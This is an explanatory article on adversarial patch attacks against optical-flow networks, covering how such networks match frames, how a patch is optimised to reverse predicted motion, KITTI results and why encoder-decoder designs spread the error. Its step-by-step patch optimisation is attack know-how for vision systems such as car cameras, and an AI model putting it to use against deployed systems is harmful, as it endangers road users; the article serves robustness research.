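# Adversarial patch attacks on optical-flow networks and why the error spreads beyond the patch

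## How networks estimate optical flow

Optical flow is the apparent two-dimensional motion of each pixel from one video frame to the next. A flow field records this motion as a vector (u, v) for each pixel in the first frame, where u and v are the horizontal and vertical distances, in pixels, that the content at that pixel has moved by the second frame. Video editing, action recognition and robot navigation use optical flow, and self-driving cars are another likely use.

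Since 2015, the usual way to estimate optical flow has been with a neural network that takes two frames and outputs the whole flow field. An adversarial patch is a small pattern that someone places in the scene, or pastes into the frames, to make the network's output wrong. *Attacking Optical Flow* (Ranjan, Janai and colleagues, 2019) reported that such a patch can corrupt the flow far beyond the patch itself, badly in some networks and hardly at all in others. Knowing how these networks compute a flow vector helps explain why they differ.

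### Brightness constancy and the aperture problem

Most methods start from the assumption of brightness constancy: a point keeps its brightness as it moves. If I(x, y, t) is the brightness at position (x, y) in frame t, then

I(x, y, t) = I(x + u, y + v, t + 1).

Classical methods, from before neural networks, search for the field (u, v) that comes closest to satisfying this equation at every pixel while keeping neighbouring vectors similar. They need the similarity condition because brightness alone doesn't determine the flow. For small motions, the equation reduces to a·u + b·v + c = 0, where a and b are the slopes of the brightness in the horizontal and vertical directions and c is its change over time, so each pixel gives only one equation for two unknowns.

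Motion seen through a small window can be ambiguous, which is called the aperture problem. For example, a large board with vertical stripes might move behind a wall that has a small round hole in it. If the board slides straight up, the view through the hole stays the same. If it slides up and to the right, only the rightward part of the motion is visible. In the equation, b is zero for vertical stripes, so v drops out.

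Regular stripes are ambiguous sideways too. If they repeat every 10 pixels, a slide of 3 pixels to the right gives the same view as a slide of 13 pixels to the right or 7 to the left. A pattern that looks the same after a shift, so that many displacements match equally well, is called self-similar. A bigger hole resolves both ambiguities once it shows a corner of the board, because the corner can only have gone to one place.

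### Endpoint error

The standard measure of a flow estimate is the endpoint error (EPE), the length in pixels of the difference between two flow vectors. If a pixel moved by (6, 2) and the network estimates (3, −2), the vectors differ by 3 pixels horizontally and 4 vertically, so the endpoint error is √(3² + 4²) = 5 pixels. The endpoint error for an image is the average over its pixels.

Average endpoint error does not show where the errors are in an image. It is 1 pixel if 1% of the flow vectors are off by 100 pixels and the rest are exact, and it is also 1 pixel if every vector is off by 1 pixel.

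### From two frames to a field of vectors

A flow network has millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes until the endpoint error on example image pairs is low. Examples with known motion are scarce because it is hard to measure the true displacement of every pixel in a real video. Fischer, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2015) therefore used synthetic data in *FlowNet*. They pasted pictures of chairs onto photographs, moved the chairs and backgrounds by known amounts, and trained networks on the resulting 22,872 image pairs. The images look unrealistic, but the trained networks still gave reasonable flow on realistic scenes.

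Most flow networks go through the same stages in the same order, starting by computing features from each frame. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights across the image and takes a weighted sum at each position. After several such layers, every position holds a feature vector, a list of numbers that summarises the edges and textures nearby. The layers often move their grids in steps of two, which halves the resolution each time. *RAFT* (Teed and Deng, 2020) computes 256 numbers per position on a map at one-eighth of the image's resolution. The network applies the same weights to both frames, so a given part of the scene should get a similar feature vector in each.

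Next comes the comparison, in a correlation layer. The layer takes the feature vector at a position x₁ in the first frame and the one at a candidate position x₂ in the second, multiplies them number by number and adds up the products (the dot product). Similar vectors give a high score. Fischer and colleagues define the operation for small square neighbourhoods:

c(x₁, x₂) = Σ f₁(x₁ + o) · f₂(x₂ + o),

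where f₁ and f₂ are the two feature maps and the sum runs over all offsets o within the square. In the network they actually trained the square is a single position, so the sum has just one term. The layer has no weights of its own. It compares whatever features arrive, and training can change its output only by changing those features.

Comparing every position in the first frame with every position in the second takes a lot of computation, so Fischer and colleagues limited the search to positions up to 20 away in each direction and sampled every second one. That leaves 21 × 21 = 441 candidate displacements for each position in the first frame.

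The output of the correlation layer is the cost volume, a table with one score per position and candidate displacement. Despite the name, a high score means a good match. In an invented example, one position has five candidate displacements, from two steps left to two steps right. A distinctive corner that moved one step right might score 1, 2, 1, 9, 1, with a single peak. A stripe pattern that repeats every two steps and made the same move might score 1, 9, 1, 9, 1, so the scores don't show whether it moved left or right. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2022) write in *FlowFormer* that repeated patterns and featureless regions make it hard to find the right match in a cost volume, and that it is harder still when a network uses only the scores from a local window.

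The last stage turns scores into vectors. Further convolutional layers read the cost volume, usually together with features of the first frame, and compute the flow from a weighted mixture of scores at many positions, rather than simply picking the displacement with the highest score. Each vector therefore depends on its neighbours' scores as well as its own. In *Learning to Estimate Hidden Motions with Global Motion Aggregation*, Jiang, Campbell and colleagues (2021) point out that the convolutions in this stage of Teed and Deng's network learn to model spatial smoothness, which classical methods had to impose by hand. This helps on ordinary video, because a pixel with no clear match can take on the motion of the pixels around it, but it also lets misleading scores in one place affect vectors elsewhere.

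### Two receptive fields

The receptive field of a value inside a network is the area of the input image that can influence that value. The receptive field grows with every layer. If each layer moves a 3 × 3 grid of weights across its input in steps of two, a value depends on 3 × 3 pixels of the image after one layer, 7 × 7 after two, and 15 × 15 after three.

Flow networks have two distinct receptive fields. One is the field before matching, the image area that influences a single feature vector when it enters the correlation layer. If a striped surface fills this field, the feature vector contains nothing that distinguishes one stripe from the next, so many candidate displacements score equally well. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* (Schrodi, Saikia and Brox, 2021) explicitly links this ambiguity to the aperture problem. The field's size varies considerably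 between networks (31 × 31 pixels in one of Fischer and colleagues' designs, 106 × 106 in Teed and Deng's).

The other is the field of the final output, the area that can influence one vector of the finished flow. It also covers the processing after matching, so it is usually far larger. Some designers enlarge it on purpose. *PWC-Net* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2017) ends with seven layers of 3 × 3 weights. Several of these have wide gaps between the weights, so they draw on positions further apart. The combined reach of the seven layers works out to 67 positions on a quarter-resolution map, or 268 pixels of the original image, on top of the reach of all earlier layers.

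A patch can alter a flow vector only if it overlaps that vector's final receptive field, so the extent of this field limits how far the error can spread. The actual spread may be much smaller, because a network with a wide final receptive field may still give almost no weight to distant pixels. The field's size alone is not enough to determine whether it does.

### Eight networks

Fischer and colleagues proposed two networks that are similar enough for a nearly controlled comparison. FlowNetS stacks the two frames into a single input and feeds them through a plain encoder-decoder network, which shrinks the image to a coarse feature map and then enlarges it to produce the output. Six of its nine convolutional layers halve the resolution, so the smallest feature map has 1/64 of the image's width and height. The decoder then doubles the resolution four times, adding finer features from the encoder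 at each step. FlowNetS has no correlation layer, so any matching must happen inside ordinary convolutions.

FlowNetC is the same design with a correlation layer. Two identical streams, one per frame, compute features, which the correlation layer compares, while a side branch carries features past that layer. The rest is again an encoder-decoder. Fischer and colleagues found that the two networks performed about equally well, each doing better on some datasets. When Ilg, Mayer and colleagues (2016) trained both under the same conditions in *FlowNet 2.0*, FlowNetC did better, with an error of 3.04 pixels against 3.79 on scenes from the animated film *Sintel*, a common test set.

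Ilg and colleagues built FlowNet2 from these parts by stacking a FlowNetC followed by two FlowNetS networks. Between stages, FlowNet2 warps the second frame, shifting its pixels back by the flow found so far, so that the next network only has to correct the remaining motion. A separate network handles very small motions, and a small fusion network merges its output with the stack's. FlowNetC is the only part with a correlation layer, and its mistakes become input to the rest of the stack.

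SpyNet belongs to a different family, the spatial pyramid networks, which estimate flow at low resolution first and correct it at each finer resolution. The idea is older than neural networks. Halving an image six times shrinks a motion of 64 pixels to a single pixel, which is easy to estimate. SpyNet, introduced in *Optical Flow Estimation using a Spatial Pyramid Network* (Ranjan and Black, 2016), first estimates a rough flow from tiny versions of both frames. At each larger size, it enlarges the flow, warps the second frame with it, and uses a small five-layer network to add a correction. It has no cost volume at any level and about 1.2 million weights, compared with 39 million for FlowNetC.

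PWC-Net combines the pyramid with matching. Sun and colleagues build the pyramid from learned features instead of shrunken images. At each level, the network warps the second frame's features with the flow from the level above and then computes a cost volume. Because warping removes most of the motion, a search of 4 positions in each direction is enough; at the coarsest level, 4 positions correspond to 256 pixels of the original image. The context network, which is the seven-layer ending described above, then refines the flow.

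RAFT, Teed and Deng's network, keeps a single flow field at one-eighth resolution instead of a pyramid of flow estimates. Teed and Deng argue that coarse-to-fine networks tend to miss small fast objects and have trouble recovering from errors made at the coarse levels. RAFT computes an all-pairs cost volume, which holds a score for every position in the first frame against every position in the second. The flow field starts at zero, and a recurrent unit (a block of layers that runs repeatedly with the same weights) looks up the scores around the current estimate, adds a correction and repeats. The lookup also uses versions of the cost volume averaged over larger blocks, the coarsest of which extends its range to 256 pixels in each direction. At every repetition, the unit also receives features that a separate context encoder extracts from the first frame alone, so RAFT has information about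 the scene that doesn't come from matching.

A driving frame of 1242 × 375 pixels has roughly 7,300 positions at one-eighth resolution. The all-pairs volume contains a score for every pairing of a position in one frame with a position in the next, which makes more than 50 million scores. Each position has about 7,300 candidate matches, compared with 441 in FlowNetC.

The two most recent designs add attention, in which each position takes a weighted average of information from all other positions, with weights that depend on the content at both positions. GMA, by Jiang and colleagues, adds one attention module to RAFT. The module passes motion information between positions that look alike in the first frame, on the assumption that they probably belong to the same object and move together. It is meant to estimate motion for points that are hidden in the second frame and so have no match there.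 On the clean version of the *Sintel* training scenes, GMA cut the error at such points from 5.36 to 4.25 pixels, while the error at visible points fell only from 0.32 to 0.29.

FlowFormer applies attention to the cost volume. Huang and colleagues compress each position's scores into a few short vectors, or tokens, then alternate between attention among the tokens of one position and attention across positions. A decoder modelled on the one in RAFT repeatedly queries these tokens to refine the flow. Huang and colleagues call this an encoder-decoder architecture, referring to the encoding and decoding of the cost volume rather than the shrinking and enlarging of the image in FlowNetS.

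| Network | Year | Overall layout | Cost volume | Other parts that matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetS | 2015 | Encoder-decoder | None | Finer encoder features rejoin in the decoder |
| FlowNetC | 2015 | Encoder-decoder | One, with 441 displacements per position | Side branch past the correlation layer |
| FlowNet2 | 2016 | Stack: one FlowNetC, then two FlowNetS | Only in the FlowNetC | Warping between stages; small-motion and fusion networks |
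| SpyNet | 2016 | Spatial pyramid of images | None | Warping at each level |
| PWC-Net | 2017 | Spatial pyramid of features | One per level, short range | Warping at each level; context network |
| RAFT | 2020 | One flow field at one-eighth resolution | All pairs, at four scales | Context encoder; repeated refinement |
| GMA | 2021 | As RAFT | As RAFT | Attention between look-alike positions in the first frame |
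| FlowFormer | 2022 | One flow field at one-eighth resolution | All pairs, compressed into tokens | Attention within and across positions; repeated refinement |

### The KITTI 2015 benchmark

Most results on patch attacks come from KITTI 2015, a benchmark of real street scenes filmed from a moving car. Menze and Geiger (2015), in *Object Scene Flow for Autonomous Vehicles*, made it by annotating 400 scenes from existing recordings, which KITTI's *Scene Flow Evaluation 2015* splits evenly into training and test sets. The older KITTI 2012 contains only static surroundings, while the 2015 scenes also include moving vehicles, which made the true flow, or ground truth, harder to establish. A laser scanner on the car measured the static background, but its ten sweeps a second were too slow to capture moving vehicles properly, so the annotators fitted detailed computer models of cars to the data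 and derived the vehicles' motion from the models.

Many pixels in KITTI have no ground-truth flow vector. Sky pixels, for example, have none because the laser gets no return from the sky. Fischer and colleagues put the share of labelled pixels in the 2012 set at about half. Endpoint error on KITTI is therefore averaged over the labelled pixels only, so it doesn't change if a patch ruins the flow across an unlabelled stretch of sky.

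Errors on this benchmark are also large without an attack, at least for networks trained without KITTI scenes. On the 200 training scenes without a patch, Schrodi and colleagues measured errors of 5.86 pixels for RAFT, 11.50 for FlowNetC and 24.26 for SpyNet. An error of 20 pixels under attack would be more than three times RAFT's unattacked error but lower than SpyNet's, so an error under attack means little without the unattacked error for the same network.

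## How the patch is made and how far its effect reaches

Ranjan and colleagues adapted their attack from image classification, where earlier researchers had shown that a small engineered sticker in a scene can make a network misclassify an object. Because a flow network outputs motion vectors instead of class labels, they designed their patch to reverse the direction of the flow vectors across the frame.

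### Optimising the patch

Making a patch resembles training a network, except that the network's weights stay fixed and the pixels of the patch change instead. For a white-box patch, the attacker has full access to the network and can calculate how a small change to any patch pixel would alter the output. Each round goes as follows:

1. Take two consecutive frames from a video and run the network on them. The resulting flow (u, v) is the clean prediction.
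2. Draw a random position in the frame, a random rotation of up to 10° either way and a random change of size of up to 5%.
3. Paste the patch, rotated and resized, into both frames at the same position.
4. Run the network on the altered frames to get the attacked flow (ũ, ṽ).
5. Compute the cosine of the angle between the clean and attacked vectors, and nudge the patch's pixels in the direction that lowers it.

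As a formula, the patch they look for is

p̂ = argmin_p E [ (u, v) · (ũ, ṽ) / ( ‖(u, v)‖ ‖(ũ, ṽ)‖ ) ],

with (u, v) = F(I₁, I₂) and (ũ, ṽ) = F(A(I₁, p, δ, l), A(I₂, p, δ, l)).

F is the network, I₁ and I₂ are the two frames, and A(I, p, δ, l) is frame I with patch p rotated and resized by δ, then pasted in at position l. The double bars denote vector length, and E is the average over frame pairs, positions and transformations. Because of this average, the optimisation favours patterns that do damage almost anywhere over ones that work at only one spot in one street.

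The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the attacked and clean vectors. It is 1 where they point the same way, 0 where they are at right angles and −1 where they are opposite, so the average is lowest when every vector has reversed.

The procedure uses the network's clean prediction instead of the true flow. KITTI's public labels cover only 200 training pairs, and only some of the pixels in each, whereas a clean prediction takes one extra run of the network and covers every pixel of any video. Ranjan and colleagues could therefore optimise their patches on about 32,000 unlabelled KITTI frames. Later work also makes this substitution. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) uses the clean prediction when there is no ground truth. *Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks* (You, Jiang and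 colleagues, 2026) aims to maximise the difference from the clean flow, although it attacks with infrared lamps instead of a patch.

The patch has the same position, angle and size in both frames, so the true flow at each of its pixels is (0, 0), however the scene behind it moves. A sticker on the windscreen in front of a car's camera would behave like this. The true flow outside the patch is unchanged, but some points next to the patch move behind it by the second frame, so a network has nothing to match them with. Any object pasted into the frames would cause a little error of this kind around its edge.

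### What the cosine leaves out

The cosine depends only on direction. If the clean vector at a pixel is (6, 2), attacked vectors of (−0.6, −0.2) and (−60, −20) both give a cosine of −1, but they differ from the clean vector by about 7 and 70 pixels respectively. The attack is not designed to make the errors large, so the very large ones in the results below are a by-product of reversing the vectors.

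The choice of objective also affects how strong an attack is. In *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow*, Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn (2022) compared objectives for a different attack, which slightly alters every pixel of the frame. They tried to reverse RAFT's flow on KITTI. Minimising the endpoint error to the reversed flow left RAFT's output an average of 18.84 pixels away from it, compared with 86.00 pixels when they used the cosine. They also point out that Ranjan and colleagues gave up some strength by requiring one round patch to work on many images, at any position and at slightly different angles. Resisting the 2019 patches is therefore a fairly mild test of a network.

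### White-box results

Ranjan and colleagues made separate patches for five networks: FlowNetC, FlowNet2, SpyNet, PWC-Net and Back2Future. Back2Future has a spatial pyramid much like PWC-Net's, but it was trained on video without ground-truth flow. None of the five had been trained on KITTI.

Ranjan and colleagues attacked each network with patches 25, 51, 102 and 153 pixels across. These sizes probably come from the software. OECD's *flow attack*, a catalogue entry for the published code, gives patch size as a share of the training image, which is 256 pixels by default, and 10, 20, 40 and 60% of 256 round down to these four numbers. For the test, the researchers resized the 200 KITTI 2015 training scenes to 1280 × 384 pixels and pasted the patch at one random position in each. The table gives the average endpoint error in pixels.

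| Network | No patch | 25 px (0.1%) | 51 px (0.5%) | 102 px (2.1%) | 153 px (4.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 14.56 | 29.07 | 40.27 | 82.41 | 95.32 |
| FlowNet2 | 11.90 | 17.04 | 24.42 | 38.57 | 59.58 |
| SpyNet | 20.26 | 20.59 | 21.00 | 21.22 | 21.00 |
| PWC-Net | 11.03 | 11.37 | 11.50 | 11.86 | 12.52 |
| Back2Future | 17.49 | 18.04 | 18.24 | 18.73 | 18.43 |

The smallest patch, about a thousandth of the image, doubled FlowNetC's error, and the largest multiplied it by six and a half. FlowNet2's error also rose with every increase in patch size. The three pyramid networks hardly changed. Their biggest rise in error was 1.49 pixels, for PWC-Net with the largest patch, and SpyNet did slightly better with the largest patch than with the second-largest. The test scaled the input images for FlowNetC and FlowNet2 incorrectly, which made their errors too high with and without a patch,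 but FlowNetC remains vulnerable with the scaling corrected.

### One patch against seven methods

An attacker would rarely have access to a real car's network, so Ranjan and colleagues made a universal patch by optimising a single pattern against FlowNet2 and PWC-Net together. They tested it on all five networks and on two classical methods, LDOF and EpicFlow. LDOF works from image derivatives, while EpicFlow starts from sparse matches between the frames.

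In the main version of this test, they also made the patch move as though it were attached to a fixed object in the street. They placed it at a random position in the first frame and gave it a random depth between the camera and the objects behind it. They then used KITTI's record of the car's motion to calculate where the patch would appear in the second frame and how its shape would change. Where KITTI had no such record, the patch stayed still. A second version kept it still in every case, as in the white-box tests.

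| Method | No patch | Patch moves with the scene | Patch still relative to the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 (used to make the patch) | 11.90 | 36.13 | 30.99 |
| PWC-Net (used to make the patch) | 11.03 | 11.01 | 11.16 |
| FlowNetC | 14.56 | 86.12 | 77.78 |
| SpyNet | 20.26 | 20.39 | 20.65 |
| Back2Future | 17.49 | 17.44 | 17.76 |
| EpicFlow | 4.52 | 4.66 | 4.57 |
| LDOF | 9.20 | 9.17 | 9.30 |

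The patch barely affected PWC-Net, even though it had been optimised against that network. It affected FlowNetC most, although FlowNetC was not used to make it. This is not very surprising, because FlowNet2 contains a FlowNetC, and a pattern that disrupts one is likely to disrupt the other. The two classical methods changed by at most 0.14 pixels. Moving the patch made little difference to these results overall, so the attack doesn't depend on the patch staying still, although the optimisation assumed that it would.

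The universal patch also did more harm than some of the white-box patches, which were each tailored to a single network. Ranjan and colleagues give its size as about 0.5% of the image in one passage and about 1% in another. When held still, it raised FlowNetC's error to 77.78 pixels. FlowNetC's own patch raised the error to 40.27 pixels at 0.5% of the image and 82.41 at 2.1%. The white-box errors are therefore not upper limits, because the optimisation can miss a more harmful pattern of similar size.

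### How much of the error lies outside the patch

Simple arithmetic on the average errors already narrows down where the damage lies. If a patch covers a share s of the pixels and changes nothing elsewhere, then

rise in average error = s × average rise on the patch.

The 102-pixel patch raised FlowNetC's average error from 14.56 to 82.41 pixels, an increase of 67.85. A square of that width covers 102 × 102 = 10,404 of the image's 491,520 pixels, which is the 2.1% in the table. If all the extra error had been on the patch, the error there would have risen by an average of 67.85 / 0.0212, or about 3,200 pixels, more than twice the image's 1,336-pixel diagonal. A network can in principle output a vector of any length, but errors that large across the whole patch are hard to believe. It is much more plausible that smaller errors cover a large part of the frame.

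PWC-Net's average error rose by 0.83 pixels with a patch of the same size. If the whole increase fell within the patch, the error there would rise by about 39 pixels on average, which is quite possible. The example images in the 2019 paper suggest that the error is local, and Ranjan and colleagues describe the damage to PWC-Net and Back2Future as contained within the patch.

The evidence that the error spreads beyond the patch is stronger for FlowNetC than for FlowNet2. If the smallest patch had affected only the pixels it covered, FlowNetC's error there would have had to rise by about 11,400 pixels to produce the measured average. The same calculation for FlowNet2 gives about 4,000 pixels. With the 102-pixel patch, FlowNet2's average rise of 26.67 pixels corresponds to 1,260 pixels on the patch, which is just under the image width, so the case for FlowNet2 rests more on the smallest patch.

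These figures are approximate, mainly because the average covers only KITTI's labelled pixels, and a patch that covers 2.1% of the image may cover a larger or smaller share of those. If only half the image had labels and every pixel under the patch were labelled, the share would double and FlowNetC's required rise would fall to about 1,600 pixels, still longer than the image diagonal. However, the patch is round and fills only 79% of its square, or about 1.7% of the image, which would increase the required rise to roughly 4,100 pixels.

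As a direct check, Ranjan and colleagues also recomputed the average error for the universal patch that moves with the scene, this time without the pixels under the patch. Leaving out so few pixels made no visible difference to the errors of the unattacked networks.

| Network | No patch | Attacked, all pixels | Attacked, patch left out | Rise, all pixels | Rise, patch left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
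| FlowNetC | 14.56 | 86.12 | 80.69 | +71.56 | +66.13 |
| FlowNet2 | 11.90 | 36.13 | 34.18 | +24.23 | +22.28 |
| SpyNet | 20.26 | 20.39 | 20.50 | +0.13 | +0.24 |
| PWC-Net | 11.03 | 11.01 | 11.08 | −0.02 | +0.05 |
| Back2Future | 17.49 | 17.44 | 17.59 | −0.05 | +0.10 |

For FlowNetC and FlowNet2, about nine-tenths of the extra error lies outside the patch, because far more pixels are outside it than on it. The error per pixel is still much higher on the patch. If the patch covers 1% of the labelled pixels, FlowNetC's error there has to average about 620 pixels to raise the overall figure from 80.69 to 86.12.

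The pyramid networks each did slightly worse outside the patch than the average over all pixels suggests. PWC-Net and Back2Future seem to improve when all pixels are counted, but get slightly worse when the patch pixels are left out. The patch pixels must have had below-average errors, perhaps because a bold pattern is easier to follow than the piece of road or hedge it covers. The amounts are at most a quarter of a pixel, but they show that a patch can affect the flow outside it without raising the average error.

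Neither column shows how far the error spreads from the patch. A 66-pixel rise in average error could come from errors of 6,600 pixels in 1% of the image or 132 pixels in half of it. The example images suggest the error is widespread. Ranjan and colleagues report that patches covering about 0.5% of the image can affect up to 50% of it in the encoder-decoder networks, especially when the patch is near the centre.

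### Ground truth or clean prediction

Ranjan and colleagues optimised their patches against the clean prediction but scored them against the true flow. Schmalfuss and colleagues argue for using the clean prediction in scoring too. They define a network's robustness as the average endpoint error between its attacked and clean predictions, so a lower value means a more robust network. They argue that comparing with the true flow mixes robustness with accuracy, and that an attack that alters the images may also alter the true flow. Correcting the true flow is easy for a still patch, but nobody knows how to correct it when the attack changes every pixel in the frame.

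The two scores can give very different results. Suppose a car moves 10 pixels to the right, and the network's clean prediction is 4 pixels and its attacked prediction is 16. The error against the truth is 6 pixels both times, so that score shows no effect, even though the prediction has moved by 12 pixels. The rise in error against the truth can never be larger than the distance from the clean prediction, but it can be much smaller, or even negative. This matters most for networks that are inaccurate to begin with, like SpyNet, because a vector that is already wrong can change a lot without its error increasing.

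Scoring against the network's prediction on clean frames has the opposite weakness because it ignores accuracy. A network that always predicted zero motion would be useless but get a perfect robustness score, so Schmalfuss and colleagues report accuracy separately.

When the score is error against the true flow, percentage increases are also harder to compare, because the same added error is a larger percentage for a network that is more accurate without a patch. In tests by Schrodi and colleagues with 102-pixel patches at the worst position in each frame, PWC-Net's error rose from 12.55 to 18.08 pixels and RAFT's from 5.86 to 8.48. Both errors rose by about 44%, but PWC-Net's increase was more than twice as large in pixels.

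### Counting the patch or leaving it out

If the patch is stationary, a network that predicts zero motion on it is correct when the reference is the true flow. The same output counts as an error when the reference is the network's prediction on the unpatched frames, because that prediction gives the motion of whatever the patch now hides.

The penalty can make up most of a low score. When Schmalfuss and colleagues tested 102-pixel patches of the 2019 kind on KITTI, RAFT's flow differed from its clean prediction by an average of 0.76 pixels, counting the patch area. Another of their experiments implies that RAFT's clean vectors on these scenes average about 32 pixels in length. A round 102-pixel patch covers about 1.75% of a KITTI frame. If RAFT had correctly found zero motion on the patch and its flow elsewhere had not changed, it would still have scored about 0.0175 × 32 = 0.56 pixels.

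Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2023), in *Detection Defenses*, avoid this by leaving the patch out. They note that there are two reasonable views of it. One treats the patch as a real object in the scene with a true flow of zero. The other treats it as part of the attack, and then the right answer is the motion of the scene behind it. To avoid having to choose, they compute the outside-patch error

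EPE_P = (1 / (MN − P)) Σ ‖f_i − f_i^A‖,

where MN is the number of pixels in the image, P the number under the patch, f the clean flow and f^A the attacked flow, and the sum runs over the pixels outside the patch. They leave the patch out of the cosine during optimisation as well, so that their patches aim only at the surroundings. With 100-pixel patches on KITTI, FlowNetC scored 73.74 by this measure and PWC-Net 2.17.

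This measure shows most directly how far the error spreads. It excludes errors within the patch itself, which could matter a good deal if the patch were on the back of a lorry whose motion a car needed to know. It also counts the unavoidable errors at the patch's edge, where parts of the scene move out of view.

### Random, median or worst position

The 2019 tests placed the patch at one random position per scene, which gives the average harm from a patch placed without care. Schrodi and colleagues tested how much the harm depends on position by moving the patch across each frame in steps of 25 pixels and recording the network's error at every stop. A 102-pixel patch has nearly 600 such positions in a 1280 × 384 image. They reported results for the median position and for the worst-case position, where the error in that frame was largest.

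The error with the patch at its median position can be far lower than at its worst position. A simple 102-pixel striped patch raised FlowNetC's error from 11.50 pixels without an attack to 23.41 at the median position and 46.12 at the worst. PWC-Net's error rose from 12.55 to 16.87 at the worst position but fell to 12.02 at the median. RAFT's and SpyNet's median errors also fell below their unattacked errors, and they fell further with a bigger patch.

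These networks can have a median error at or below the unattacked error even if the patch does some damage outside its own area and doesn't improve their flow estimates for the street. Schrodi and colleagues set the true flow under the patch to zero, and the more robust networks often predict this correctly, so the patch replaces a difficult part of the scene with an easy one. The effect is stronger if every pixel under the patch then counts as labelled, since only some pixels in the rest of the frame do.

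The worst case has a different problem, because it uses the most damaging position in each frame, where almost any patch does some harm. Schrodi and colleagues tested a version of FlowNetC that they had altered to take in a wider area before matching. Its error rose from 18.81 pixels to 23.4 with an optimised 102-pixel patch at the worst position, and to 23.32 with a patch of unoptimised random noise. Nearly all of the optimised patch's effect came from covering up part of the scene, so a worst-case figure without a noise patch for comparison can easily make a network look more vulnerable to adversarial patterns than it is.

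## The case that encoder-decoder networks spread the error

In the 2019 tests, the two encoder-decoder networks, FlowNetC and FlowNet2, failed badly, while the output of the three spatial pyramid networks barely changed. Ranjan and colleagues concluded that the encoder-decoder layout lets the error spread and that a pyramid limits the spread.

The three pyramid networks, SpyNet, PWC-Net and Back2Future, all resisted the patches despite large differences in size and training. SpyNet has 1.2 million weights and Back2Future has 12.2 million, and only Back2Future was trained on unlabelled video. Back2Future's design is much like PWC-Net's, however, so the three are not independent cases. PWC-Net is the most useful case because it computes a cost volume at every level, so its resistance shows that a correlation layer alone is not enough to make a network fail.

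The two failures are also not independent, since FlowNet2 contains a FlowNetC. The encoder-decoder networks are much larger too (39 and 162 million weights) and were trained differently. Sun, Yang and colleagues later retrained FlowNetC with PWC-Net's training procedure. This made it 56% more accurate on the version of *Sintel* with motion blur and fog, and slightly more accurate than the whole of FlowNet2. They didn't measure resistance to patches, but the result shows how much of the difference between two networks can come from training. Comparing finished networks can't separate the effects of architecture, size and training, so Ranjan and colleagues also looked at what happens inside them.

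### The Zero-Flow test

Their Zero-Flow test works like this:

1. Make an image in which every pixel is independent random noise.
2. Paste the universal patch into it.
3. Give the network two copies of this image as its two frames.
4. Record the output of every layer, and compare it with the same layer's output for the noise image without the patch.

The two frames are identical, so the correct flow is zero everywhere, including on the patch. Nothing moves behind the patch either, which removes the unavoidable errors at its edge. If I is the noise image, Ĩ the same image with the patch, F the network and F_k the output of its k-th layer, an ineffective attack should give

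F(Ĩ, Ĩ) = 0 and F_k(Ĩ, Ĩ) = F_k(I, I).

The second condition is stricter than necessary. The patch looks different from the noise it replaces, so the features there should differ too, and a network could still turn them into zero flow. Differences far from the patch, or in the predicted flow, are better evidence of a problem.

For FlowNetC, Ranjan and colleagues published the average norm of each feature map, which measures how strongly the layer responds. The stages below are in the order the network runs them, with resolutions relative to the input image.

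| Stage of FlowNetC | Resolution | Without patch | With patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation layer | 1/8 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Encoder | 1/8 | 0.0 | 6.6 |
| Encoder | 1/16 | 0.0 | 50.3 |
| Encoder | 1/32 | 0.0 | 98.3 |
| Encoder | 1/64 | 0.0 | 196.5 |
| Flow prediction | 1/64 | 0.1 | 464.9 |
| Deconvolution | 1/32 | 0.1 | 1,015.8 |
| Flow prediction | 1/32 | 0.2 | 825.0 |
| Deconvolution | 1/16 | 0.2 | 3,035.6 |
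| Flow prediction | 1/16 | 0.1 | 717.8 |
| Deconvolution | 1/8 | 0.2 | 2,491.1 |
| Flow prediction | 1/8 | 0.1 | 316.1 |
| Deconvolution | 1/4 | 0.1 | 668.2 |
| Final flow | 1/4 | 0.1 | 78.6 |

Given two identical images, FlowNetC correctly predicts almost no motion, but it predicts large motion when the patch is added. According to Ranjan and colleagues, the encoder spreads the patch's influence across the entire image, the deconvolution layers amplify it, and the flow-prediction layers combine the two effects.

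### How one patch can reach half the frame

The first step follows largely from the geometry of the encoder. A layer's kernel is its grid of weights, and its stride is the number of positions the grid moves at a time. If neighbouring positions in the layer's input map are j pixels apart in the original image, a kernel k positions wide enlarges the receptive field by (k − 1) × j pixels. A stride of two doubles j for the next layer. The kernels and strides that Fischer and colleagues chose for FlowNetC give the following receptive fields.

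| Layer | Kernel | Stride | Spacing afterwards (px) | Receptive field (px) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 × 7 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 × 5 | 2 | 4 | 15 |
| 3 | 5 × 5 | 2 | 8 | 31 |
| 4 | 3 × 3 | 1 | 8 | 47 |
| 5 | 3 × 3 | 2 | 16 | 63 |
| 6 | 3 × 3 | 1 | 16 | 95 |
| 7 | 3 × 3 | 2 | 32 | 127 |
| 8 | 3 × 3 | 1 | 32 | 191 |
| 9 | 3 × 3 | 2 | 64 | 255 |

The late layers add most of the reach even though their kernels are small, because each step in a coarse map spans many pixels.

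The correlation layer, between layers 3 and 4, adds its search range to the receptive field. It searches up to 20 positions in each direction, which is 160 pixels at this resolution. A patch in the second frame can therefore affect the scores of positions up to 160 pixels away, because it is one of their candidate matches. This widens the field in the second frame by 320 pixels, to 575 at layer 9. *Shallow may be better* (2026), which studies networks that measure fluid motion, also divides total reach into the field before matching, the search range and the field of the layers after matching.

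When a KITTI frame is resized to 1280 × 384 pixels, the coarsest feature map has only 20 × 6 positions. A patch 51 pixels wide in the middle of the frame overlaps the receptive field of every coarse position within about 313 pixels either side of its centre, at any height. These positions span a band about 626 pixels wide, or 49% of the frame, while the patch itself covers about 0.5%. If the patch is at the left or right edge, roughly half of the band falls outside the frame, which fits the 2019 observation that patches near the centre do the most harm.

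Later layers extend the reach further. *How Do Neural Networks Estimate Optical Flow?* (2020) reports that the receptive field of FlowNetS is 383 pixels for the coarsest flow prediction and keeps growing in the enlarging layers. *What Makes Good Synthetic Training Data for Learning Disparity and Optical Flow* (2018) reports that FlowNetC processes its features as FlowNetS does after the correlation layer, so its receptive field should grow in much the same way.

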